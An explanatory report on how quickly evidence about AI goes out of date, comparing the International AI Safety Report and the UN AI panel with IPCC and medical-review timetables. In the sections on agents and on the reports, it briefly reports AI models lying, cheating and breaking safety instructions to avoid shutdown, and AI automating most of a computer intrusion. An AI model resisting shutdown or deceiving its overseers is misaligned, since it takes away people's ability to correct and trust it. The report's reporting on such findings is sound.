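# How often to assess fast-moving AI evidence: report cycles, interim updates and rapid reviews

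## What is a scientific assessment, and why does it take so long?

A scientific assessment is a structured expert judgement of the existing research on a subject, written to inform policy rather than prescribe it. Governments ask for one when a body of research has grown too large or too contested for officials to weigh themselves. The best-known assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a body of 195 member governments that has reported on climate research for more than 35 years. Artificial intelligence (AI) has had its own international assessments since 2024, with the added problem that AI systems change noticeably in the time it takes to write about them.

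A scientific assessment differs from a single study, a systematic review and a news digest, though they can look similar. A single study adds new data or a new argument on a narrow question. In a systematic review, researchers find, select and appraise all the studies on one question by a method fixed in advance, so that another team could repeat the work. An assessment contains little or no new data and covers dozens of questions, some of which have hardly been studied. Its authors judge how far the research as a whole supports each conclusion. IPCC authors, for instance, attach a level of confidence to their key findings, which according to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* reflects both the available evidence and the agreement in the literature. A news digest also covers many topics and comes out much faster, but its editors choose items because they are new, and no outside expert reviews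 it before publication.

### Two assessments of AI

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government commissioned it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An interim version came out on 17 May 2024 (UK government, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*), and the first full edition followed in January 2025. The second came out on 3 February 2026 (press release in Vietnam Investment Review, *International report maps AI safety landscape*, 2026). Short Key Updates are published between full editions. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a writing team of over 30 people with full discretion over the content. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members to an Expert Advisory Panel, which gives "technical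 feedback only", so a government's nominee can point out mistakes but cannot remove text.

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 members, chosen from over 2,600 applicants, and Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its mandate is to publish an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain, plus thematic briefs on single issues when the members see a need. The panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The panel launched its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, and the next annual report is planned for May 2027, according to the report's web page.

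### The production steps

The IPCC gives every step of an assessment its full time, so the purpose of each step is easiest to see in the IPCC's calendar. The example here is the volume on the physical science of climate change, which Working Group I, one of the IPCC's three author groups, completed in August 2021 as part of the Sixth Assessment Report.

An assessment starts with a mandate. Without one, experts appoint themselves and no government has a reason to read the result. Appointing experts under a mandate takes time. The UN panel had its resolution in August 2025 but no members until February 2026. *New Assessment Cycle*, a chapter on how the IPCC re-forms itself for each round, lists four stages in reaching an agreed outline for the report: the decision to repeat the exercise, the election of new leadership, a scoping meeting and the governments' approval of the outline.

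Scoping determines which questions the authors will answer. It helps prevent the finished report from missing what governments needed to know, and helps avoid later complaints that a topic was out of bounds. The IPCC held its scoping meeting in Addis Ababa in May 2017, and governments approved the outlines that September. The planning phase for the 2026 AI Safety Report ran from February to July 2025. During preparations, the team narrowed the subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work.

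Author selection protects against one-sidedness and the suspicion of it. Governments and observer organisations nominate candidates to the IPCC, and the leadership of each working group selects authors from those lists. Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), the selection should reflect the range of scientific views, a mix of new and experienced authors, gender balance and geography, with normally two or more authors from developing countries. *Back to basics for the IPCC* (Slade, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) recalls the argument of Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chair, that many developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists had played no part.

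Authors then search the literature and draft the report, which takes a long time. A wide search makes it harder to pick only convenient studies, and drafting in teams limits the influence of any one author's pet theory. The IPCC's rules also require authors to set out opposing views that have significant support. The call for Working Group I authors was still open in early October 2017, according to Future Earth's *Report on IPCC Plenary and the Sixth Assessment Cycle* (2017). The first draft went out for review at the end of April 2019. Selecting authors, searching the literature and writing the first draft therefore took about eighteen months. By the end, the authors had drawn on more than 14,000 publications, by the IPCC's count.

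Expert review catches errors and gaps that authors miss in their own text. IPCC rules normally allow eight weeks for it, with a minimum of six. Review editors, who write none of the chapter, check that the authors take account of every comment. The first draft drew 23,462 comments, according to the IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report Fact Sheet* (2021). The AI Safety Report has a lighter review process. Subject specialists read early drafts, and then the advisory panel reads a consolidated draft, as do companies, civil society organisations and a group of senior researchers.

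Government review tests whether officials can understand and use the text, and it reveals objections before delegates meet to agree on the summary. Starting in March 2020, governments and experts together submitted 51,387 comments on the second Working Group I draft. The comment period was planned for eight weeks, but the pandemic extended it to fourteen. In 2021, governments had another seven weeks to comment on the summary of the final draft. The AI Safety Report has no separate government round because the countries' nominees comment alongside everyone else.

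The IPCC is unusual because governments must approve its Summary for Policymakers, a step that neither AI body has. Delegates go through the summary line by line until they agree on it, but accept the long chapters as a whole, without debating the wording. IISD's *IPCC Assessment of Climate Change Science Finds Many Changes Are Irreversible* (2021) reported that approval took about 300 delegates eleven days for Working Group I. Governments that have agreed to each sentence find it hard to disown the findings afterwards. But approval also lets politics in, and *Politics of Approval*, a chapter on these sessions, describes them as the place where the IPCC's political struggles are most visible.

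Editing and translation come last and tend to get whatever time is left. Editing removes broken citations and contradictions between the summary and the chapters, and translation lets people who don't read English use an international report. The IPCC released the Working Group I report three days after the approval session ended. The UN panel's report took less than four months from first meeting to launch. The panel published its executive summary in the UN's six official languages but offers the full text in English and French.

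### Where the time goes

The Working Group I report took 51 months from the scoping meeting to the end of the approval session. The pandemic explains only a small part of that. It moved the approval session from April to July 2021, according to the IPCC's *Changes to the Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Strategic Planning Schedule* (2021). The process does have a minimum length. Slade and colleagues, who worked on the support staff for these reports, argue that two compulsory eight-week government reviews, together with scoping and administration, set "hard limits" on speed. But the report took far longer than that minimum. All the comment periods and the approval session add up to about seven of the 51 months, and most of the rest went into writing and answering reviewers' comments. The 234 authors and review editors, who are volunteers with other jobs, received some 78,000 comments on the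 three drafts, or about 330 each.

The AI Safety Report takes about a year from planning to publication, with a much smaller team and a narrower subject. The UN panel was faster still. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports holding a three-day meeting in person and over 60 virtual ones, and presents its report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts. The IPCC consults such experts before publication. The panel's report also carries a disclaimer that members need not endorse every point in it.

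So the AI bodies publish faster because fewer people review their reports beforehand and no government approves the text. Whether that trade-off makes sense depends on what the report is for. Government approval matters a lot to a negotiator who needs 195 governments to start from the same facts, but probably very little to an official who wants to know what current AI systems can do.

### Cutoff, lag and cadence

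Three things matter more to a reader than total production time. The evidence cutoff is the date after which an assessment includes no new research. The publication lag is the time from that cutoff to publication. The cadence is how often an assessment, or part of one, comes out.

For Working Group I, the evidence cutoff was 31 January 2021 and publication came on 9 August, a lag of about six months. Almost all of that time went on the final draft, the governments' comments and the approval session. The 2026 AI Safety Report covers evidence "published before December 2025" and appeared on 3 February, a lag of a little over two months. The UN panel gives no cutoff date, but its references include a news story from 1 June 2026, one month before the launch. Dropping government approval thus accounts for much of the difference in lag, but the difference in total time comes mainly from how long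 the drafting takes.

IPCC cycles last five to seven years, while the AI Safety Report has come out roughly once a year. IPCC member governments have disputed the timetable of the current cycle. The table follows three hypothetical results through the calendar of the AI Safety Report's second edition, assuming that a third edition appears in February 2027.

| Date | Event | What happens to a result |
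|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2025 | Result A appears | The 2026 edition can include it; readers wait 11 weeks |
| 30 November 2025 | Evidence cutoff | |
| 15 December 2025 | Result B appears | It misses the edition by two weeks; readers wait nearly 14 months |
| 3 February 2026 | Second edition appears | |
| 15 March 2026 | Result C appears | Readers wait nearly 11 months |
| February 2027 | Third edition appears (assumed) | Results B and C enter |

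Result B fares worst because it is already public when the 2026 edition comes out, but the edition doesn't include it. If the lag is L and the time between editions is C, a new result takes between L and L + C to enter the assessment. If results arrive evenly through the year, the average delay is L + C/2. For the AI report, with a two-month lag and annual editions, the average is eight months and the maximum is fourteen. For an IPCC working group with a six-month lag and a six-year cycle, the average is three and a half years and the maximum is six and a half. Eliminating the lag would shorten the AI report's average delay by two months, while publishing twice as often with the same lag would shorten it by three.

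Official cutoffs can also make a report seem more up to date than it is. The IPCC (2021) set two for Working Group II, which covers the impacts of climate change. New papers had to be submitted to a journal by 1 November 2020, days before the second draft was due, and accepted by 1 September 2021. The submission deadline meant that reviewers of the second draft could see the research behind it. But a study finished in December 2020 was already too late for a report that governments were to approve in February 2022. The lag before approval was between five and six months from the acceptance deadline, but more than fifteen months from the submission deadline.

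Moving the literature cutoff changes what a report contains. The pandemic led the IPCC to postpone the cutoff for Working Group I by four months. In a document for its 2021 session, the IPCC noted that many manuscripts on cutting-edge research were accepted in time to be included as a result.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers want evidence before they make large decisions about AI, but the UN panel wrote in its July 2026 report that "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to make them". The panel calls this the evidence dilemma, as do Bengio and colleagues, who write that acting early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

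Part of the delay is outside anyone's control, since it takes time to study how a new system affects jobs or crime. The assessment adds a second delay, the L to L + C of the previous section, which its organisers can control. Shortening it by skipping reviews makes policymakers more likely to act on weak evidence, while lengthening it to check everything makes them more likely to act too late. Whoever sets the cadence is therefore also deciding which of these errors is more likely. The UN panel concedes in its report that in this field "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision", but it does not settle how soon the revision should come.

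How much a delay matters depends on the finding. An explanation of how neural networks learn will usually still hold after fourteen months, but measurements of what AI systems can do may be out of date. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, if a figure was correct at the cutoff, the true value would be four to eleven times higher fourteen months later, when the next annual edition replaces it.

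## How fast do findings about AI go out of date?

Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) measured how long medical evidence reviews stay current in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* They followed 100 systematic reviews published between 1995 and 2005 and recorded the first sign that each needed updating. Each review evaluated a particular drug, device or procedure, using only trials that assigned patients to treatments at random or nearly so. The median review covered 13 studies and 2,663 participants. The team used survival analysis, a method often used to study how long patients live after a diagnosis, so a review that was still current when the follow-up ended counted as having lasted at least that long.

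### The life of a medical review

Shojania (2007) used explicit rules to decide when a review was out of date, which left less to the judgement of the person checking. A review needed updating if new trials changed its findings on a main outcome or on deaths, either by making a result gain or lose statistical significance or by changing the size of the effect by at least half. Qualitative signs also counted, such as news of a harm or a caveat that would affect doctors' decisions. An appendix listed where to look for these signs: newer pooled analyses, clinical guidelines, major textbooks and "pivotal" trials. A trial was pivotal if it had at least three times as many participants as the largest earlier one, or appeared in one of five leading medical journals.

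The median review lasted 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6) before showing a sign that it needed updating. Within two years of publication, 23% of reviews showed such a sign, and 7% had shown one before they were even published. Only 11% showed one within two years of the end of their literature search, so much of the early ageing happened between the search and publication. Reviews of cardiovascular treatments went out of date 2.7 times as fast as others, and reviews whose original trials had disagreed with each other went out of date about twice as fast as usual.

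Far more reviews need an update than turn out to be wrong. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* covers 682 reviews published in 2010 by Cochrane, a network that produces medical reviews. Their authors had updated 293 of them with a new search by mid-2017. Of these, 204 had a pooled analysis of a main outcome, and only 8 of the 204 changed their conclusion, partly because 111 of the updates added no new trials to the analysis. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results*, an article on Cochrane's pregnancy and childbirth reviews, cites similar figures from earlier work, in which 3% to 9% of updates changed results and conclusions. The half-life of a medical review is therefore a few years if any important new evidence makes it out of date, but probably far longer if only a reversed conclusion does.

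How fast findings go out of date also depends on how fast a field publishes. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites an estimate of just under three years for fields that publish quickly. It also describes updating a review of animal studies of nerve pain after three years and finding 11,000 new publications to screen.

### Age and half-life

The formulas for the delay of a new result also give the age of the evidence in a report when someone reads it. With a lag L and a time C between editions, the newest evidence is L + C/2 old on average and L + C old at most.

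How much this matters depends on the half-life. If claims fail at a constant rate and half have failed after time h, the share that still hold at age t is 2^(−t/h). This formula fits the reviews Shojania's team studied fairly well when age is measured from publication. With a half-life of 5.5 years, it gives 12% needing an update after one year and 22% after two, where the team observed 15% and 23%. It fits badly when age is measured from the end of the literature search. Measured that way, the reviews went out of date more slowly at first, presumably because large new trials take years to run. A constant rate is therefore a simplification, and probably a worse one for AI, where a single new model can make many claims obsolete on the same day.

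The table applies the formula to the International AI Safety Report's timetable, with a two-month lag and one year between editions. One column uses the medical half-life, and the other assumes a half-life of six months, chosen as an example.

| Moment | Age of newest evidence | Claims still holding, half-life 5.5 years | Claims still holding, half-life 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication day | 2 months | 98% | 79% |
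| Midway to the next edition | 8 months | 92% | 40% |
| Just before the next edition | 14 months | 86% | 20% |

For claims with the longer half-life, an annual report is more than frequent enough. Even on an IPCC timetable, with a six-month lag and a six-year cycle, 64% of them would still hold midway through the cycle. For claims with a half-life of six months, an annual report is mostly wrong for much of the year. Publishing twice a year would raise the share that still hold midway between reports from 40% to 56%, while keeping the report annual but removing the lag would raise it to 50%. However often reports come out, a two-month lag means that a fifth of these claims have already failed by publication day.

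By the same formula, four-fifths of a report's claims will still hold when the next edition appears only if L + C is less than about a third of the claims' half-life. That limit is 21 months for medical claims, but less than two months for claims with a half-life of six months. The AI report's lag alone is at least that long.

All these ages are counted from the evidence cutoff, so they leave out the time the research itself takes. METR, a group that tests what AI systems can do, typically needs one to two weeks to evaluate a model and doesn't evaluate every model.

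### Four measures of AI progress

Three of the best-known measures are the benchmarks Humanity's Last Exam, with about 2,500 very hard questions from over 100 subjects; GPQA Diamond, with PhD-level science questions; and FrontierMath, with mathematics problems that take experts hours or days.

The fourth measure is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled contractors attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long their successful attempts take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

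The starting values and the October 2025 figures come from *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), an article that accompanied the first Key Update to the AI Safety Report. The 2026 benchmark scores come from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reported them in July. The panel gave no horizon in hours, so the last horizon figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

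| Measure | Around the start of 2025 | October 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 5% | about 25% | 45% |
| GPQA Diamond | about 75% | 85% | about 95% |
| FrontierMath | about 10% | about 25% | 88% |
| METR time horizon (50% success) | about 40 minutes | over 2 hours | about 12 hours |

The panel's starting score for FrontierMath is 19%, in January 2025. The size of the early gain therefore depends on the source, but the later gain is large with either source.

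Shojania's threshold, a relative change of at least half, allows a rough comparison between these figures and medicine. Three of the four October figures had passed it by the following July. The score on Humanity's Last Exam had risen by 80%, the FrontierMath score was three and a half times as high, and the time horizon was more than five times as long. Whether GPQA Diamond passed the threshold depends on the measure, because the share of correct answers rose by only an eighth but the share of wrong answers fell by two-thirds. The time horizon passed the threshold after only about two months, when METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results on 19 December 2025. Cotra puts that model's horizon at about five hours.

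METR's most recent results are from 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that performance was weaker on tasks that require judgment.

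These four series illustrate how AI evidence ages but do not measure its half-life, and they probably exaggerate how fast a typical claim goes out of date. People follow them because they change, and all of them rely on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The research group Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability clearly accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that the acceleration may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify. Progress on everyday work looks slower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared projections from METR's benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

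To measure a half-life, researchers would have to study AI assessments the way Shojania studied medical reviews. They would list every checkable claim in an edition, decide in advance what counts as failure, and record when each claim first failed. METR measures how difficult a task AI systems can complete, not how long findings about them hold up. Because the first full AI Safety Report is less than two years old, such a study could so far only extrapolate for claims that age slowly.

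### When the test wears out

A score can also lose its meaning because the test has become too easy. In January 2026, METR reported that it had enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and that the number taking humans eight hours or more had risen from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). That was soon too few for a precise estimate. The 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 in the table has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. An assessment could therefore report the newest horizon as soon as METR published it and still tell readers little about how capable the leading models were.

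In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score near the highest level observed and their scores are too close to tell apart. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's statistical uncertainty to get a ratio R. They then computed an index, exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its uncertainty. They found high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7) in 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

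Saturation was only weakly related to a benchmark's age. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Many benchmarks seem either to saturate early or to last a long time. The sample may also understate how much benchmarks age. It included only benchmarks with up-to-date results, and those taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five, so tests that developers had already abandoned were likely to be left out.

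The count of 29 depends heavily on how the index treats the number of questions in a benchmark. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of that number, so a 400-question test counts as if it had 20. If the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 88%, the index is 0.96, or very high saturation. Counting all 400 questions lowers it to 0.44, or moderate saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question in their own data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands. The ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed, so it is more trustworthy than the headline share.

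Benchmarks did not seem to hold up better when their questions were kept secret or when they asked for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice, though the evidence on secrecy is weak because the sample included only four private benchmarks. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of the same age. Larger ones did too, but this is partly a result of how the index is built, since more questions mean less noise. Organisers of an assessment can make its editions comparable by using the same tests in each, but many of those tests will no longer separate the leading systems by the time the next edition is due.

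### Which claims age fastest

Statements on the same page of an assessment can go out of date at very different rates. The order below, from fastest to slowest, is a judgement based on the cases that follow, and the lifetimes are rough.

| Kind of claim | What makes it fail | Likely life |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the best system | A better system | Months |
| Statement that systems cannot do something | One system that can | Months to a few years, with a sudden end |
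| Description of safeguards | A new model, policy or way around them | Until the next major release |
| Rate of progress | A change in how developers build systems | One to two years |
| Causal finding on jobs or health | Better data, or a change in the setting | Years |

A dated benchmark score stays true, but the reader's assumption that it describes current systems goes out of date. For example, the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models answered about 26% of Humanity's Last Exam in August 2025. Putting the date in the same sentence as the score is an easy way to limit this problem.

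**Statements about what AI systems cannot do** go out of date much faster than statements about what they can do. Once one system has managed a task, later ones usually manage it too, but any new release can disprove a claim that systems cannot do something. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR staff found none of the designs useful, yet they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Forecasts that set an upper limit can go out of date in the same way. On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative".

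Bengio (2025), in the Second Key Update to the same report, wrote that it is often uncertain how well current safeguards prevent harm, and that their effectiveness varies over time and between applications. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added protections to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological or chemical weapons. A list of a company's safeguards can therefore be out of date as soon as its next model appears. Structural claims last longer, such as the UN panel's point that developers who let others download a model cannot monitor how people use it, which remains true when new models are released.

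Estimates of how fast AI is improving have gone out of date more slowly than estimates of what it can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the March 2025 METR paper that introduced the time horizon, estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In July 2026, the UN panel gave a range of four to seven months. The estimated doubling time changed by less than a factor of two, while the horizon grew from 50 minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 14. Measurement errors also affect the doubling time less than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long humans take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is equivalent to five to eight months of progress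 at the panel's rates.

The rate of progress can also change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on Anthropic which put progress since October 2025 at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons also vary by type of task. METR's note on the limits of time horizons (2026) gives horizons for operating a computer by sight that are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, so readers who apply the software trend to office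 work in general will be wrong however recent the figure is.

**Causal findings.** In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI had had very little effect on overall employment and wages. Nine months later, the UN panel cited a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and almost no effect in Danish data. These results don't contradict each other or the earlier statement, because each covers a particular group, country and period. The panel's findings on health also depend on their setting. AI helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it saved patients' sight because a care network was already there to treat them. The need for follow-up care will outlast any of the models involved. Causal findings stay current the longest, but they arrive so late that the systems studied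 may be several generations old by the time an assessment can cite them.

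## Were the AI reports already outdated when they appeared?

The International AI Safety Report has come out three times since May 2024, once as an interim version and twice in full. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* followed in July 2026. All four got the direction of AI progress right. But newer systems had made some of the two full safety reports' claims about AI's abilities outdated before publication, even though the publication lag was only about two months for each.

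| Report | Evidence cutoff | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim safety report | No date in its opening summary | 17 May 2024 | About 6 months at most |
| First full safety report | 5 December 2024 | January 2025 | About 8 weeks at most |
| Second full safety report | 30 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 9 weeks |
| UN panel's *Preliminary Report* | No date, but cites a source from 1 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 1 month at most |

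The lags for the interim report and the UN report are upper limits. In his foreword to the UK government's interim report, Bengio mentions six months of work, so the cutoff cannot have been much more than six months before publication.

The next edition shows how the interim report aged. In May 2024, the UK government's interim report stated that some AI models could "write short computer programs". Eight months later, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) used almost the same sentence without the word "short". It also reported that, in between, AI had reached expert level in some tests of scientific reasoning and programming. Researchers had built systems that could find and exploit some security flaws on their own, and the price of using AI of a given ability had dropped sharply. One company had raised its biological risk rating for its best model from low to medium.

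### The o3 note

Bengio's team stopped writing the first full report on 5 December 2024. Later that month, before the report was published, OpenAI shared early test results for o3, an unreleased model. Bengio left the chapters unchanged and added a two-page note at the front. He wrote that o3 showed "significantly stronger performance than any previous model" on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and that it did better than many human experts on some of them. It also achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he and many other experts had, until shortly before, considered too hard for AI.

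Bengio took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. The results also suggested that developers could overcome some earlier limits through inference scaling, or giving a trained model more computing power while it works on a problem. That makes a model more expensive to use, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown that costs could fall. It released its model R1 in January 2025, days before the report came out, and Bengio included one sentence about it in the note. According to TechRepublic's *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress*, the journal *Nature* put the cost of one experiment at over $370 with OpenAI's earlier model o1 and less than $10 with R1.

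Neither development contradicted the chapters, which had already reported the falling prices and described inference scaling as a new approach that had shown potential. However, the main text did not show how far both trends had moved since early December.

The note was less helpful on risk. Bengio named cyberattacks, biological attacks, the labour market, loss of control and energy use as areas that o3 might affect. But he had only a company's early scores for a model that the public could not use, and no evidence of its real-world effects. He therefore asked readers to bear in mind that "AI has gained capabilities since the report was written". At least four statements in the key findings and the executive summary, including the one on how fast AI might advance, have footnotes citing the note. An official who read the note would learn that the risk assessments were behind, but not whether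 the chapter on cyberattacks was slightly or badly out of date.

Even so, a note like this is probably the best remedy once the chapters are finished. Its author can write it in days, whereas revised chapters would presumably have had to go back to the reviewers. It also warns readers who might otherwise assume that a report published in January describes AI as of January.

In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. In November, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in a computer intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Both developments came in time for the second full edition to cover them.

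### Coding, mathematics and cyber capability

The second edition has no note on late developments, although its coding figures needed one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that the most capable systems managed "only 50% success on tasks lasting just over two hours", as measured by METR's time horizon. For 80% success, the tasks had to be as short as 25 minutes. The two-hour figure was correct at the cutoff. But on 19 December 2025, over six weeks before the report came out, METR's results put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours, more than twice as long. By early March, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

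A summary table in the edition also lists "independently executing multi-day projects" among the tasks that most experts agree AI cannot perform. Twelve hours is one and a half working days. A 50% success rate at that length did not refute the statement, but AI could improve only a little more before the statement became false, and it was meant to last a year.

In mathematics, the same table lists problems that require "novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning" as beyond current AI. Bengio and colleagues also cited a Forecasting Research Institute study in which experts gave AI a 50% chance of reaching 55% accuracy on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported a best score of 88% on the benchmark. The comparison is inexact because the panel's figure covers three tiers of difficulty. Still,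 within months of the report, AI had reached a level that experts had expected around 2030.

The cyber chapter was less outdated. Bengio and colleagues described AI as particularly good at finding software vulnerabilities (weaknesses that an attacker can exploit). Their main example was a competition in which an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities the organisers planted in real software. They also wrote that AI could not yet carry out whole attacks by itself, because it lost track of long sequences of steps and failed to recover from simple errors.

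In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a model called Mythos. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that advanced models found software flaws within a few weeks of testing, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. Another flaw, in the widely used video-processing program FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated testing tools had run that piece of code 5 million times without detecting it. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities, the best score rose to 83.1%, from 66.6% for the previous generation of models and 22.6% a year earlier.

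These results confirm what the February edition said about finding vulnerabilities, but its chapter focused on planted bugs, so few readers would have expected the scale. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The panel calls this a 1,000% surge, but its own figures give an increase of at least 1,300%. The discoveries alone do not contradict the statement about whole attacks, because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

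### Agents that break instructions

The UN report used the most recent material of the four, including cyber evidence from April and May 2026, but some of its evidence was older. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a 2024 survey for its statement that AI models lie and cheat to avoid being shut down. It also reports that AI agents outperform human researchers on research engineering tasks of up to two hours but do worse on eight-hour tasks, a result already in the February safety report. Because AI had improved since that study, the panel called the result "a floor, not a ceiling". This brief warning is useful because readers can see from it that the result probably understates what AI can do now.

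The panel wrote more generally about agents that disobey, saying that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions and that evidence of violations is accumulating. Its example was of AI systems that had violated safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid being shut down. More incidents came to light that July, and the panel later issued a separate brief on that summer's events.

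New incidents can make such a passage inadequate, but they can hardly prove it wrong, because each one adds to the accumulating evidence. A reader on 1 July learned from the executive summary that violations happen, but not how often they happen or how serious one might be outside the laboratory. The passage was correct, but it would have been little help to an official deciding which agents to allow into a power company's network.

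### Fifteen claims sorted

The table sorts fifteen headline claims from the four reports. A claim is "still true" if later evidence supports it roughly as written. It is "true but understated" if its wording is still accurate but would lead a reader to expect much less than the later evidence shows. It is "overtaken" if it no longer holds as a statement about the present. Most of the later evidence comes from the February 2026 safety report and the UN report. The exceptions are the time horizons from METR's results, the price comparison that TechRepublic repeated, and the incidents that came to light in July 2026, after the UN report's launch.

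| Claim | Made in | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts disagree on whether progress will be slow or extremely rapid | May 2024 | Little consensus in February 2026 | Still true |
| Understanding of AI models' inner workings is limited | May 2024 | "Poorly understood" in February 2026 | Still true |
| Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI is uncertain | February 2026 | Depends partly on how far defenders adopt AI (July 2026) | Still true |
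| Reliable safety testing before release has become harder | February 2026 | UN panel reports the same problem | Still true |
| Nothing guarantees that agents follow instructions, and violations are accumulating | July 2026 | Further incidents that month | Still true |
| Some models can write short programs | May 2024 | Half of 12-hour software tasks completed by March 2026 | True but understated |
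| AI can do cybersecurity tasks of low and medium complexity | January 2025 | Flaws found that had survived decades of human review | True but understated |
| The price of a given level of ability has dropped sharply | January 2025 | Over $370 with o1, under $10 with R1 | True but understated |
| One company raised its biological risk rating from low to medium | January 2025 | Three companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out serious help to novices | True but understated |
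| At least 700 million people use leading AI systems weekly | February 2026 | Over a billion by July 2026 | True but understated |
| Agents beat human researchers on research engineering tasks of up to two hours | July 2026 | The panel itself calls this a floor | True but understated |
| AI-enabled hacking could emerge | May 2024 | Strong evidence of criminal and state use by February 2026 | Overtaken |
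| The best systems succeed half the time on tasks of just over two hours | February 2026 | About five hours in December 2025 | Overtaken before publication |
| AI cannot solve mathematics that needs novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning | February 2026 | 88% on FrontierMath | Overtaken |
| Even chance of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 | February 2026 | 88% in 2026 | Overtaken |

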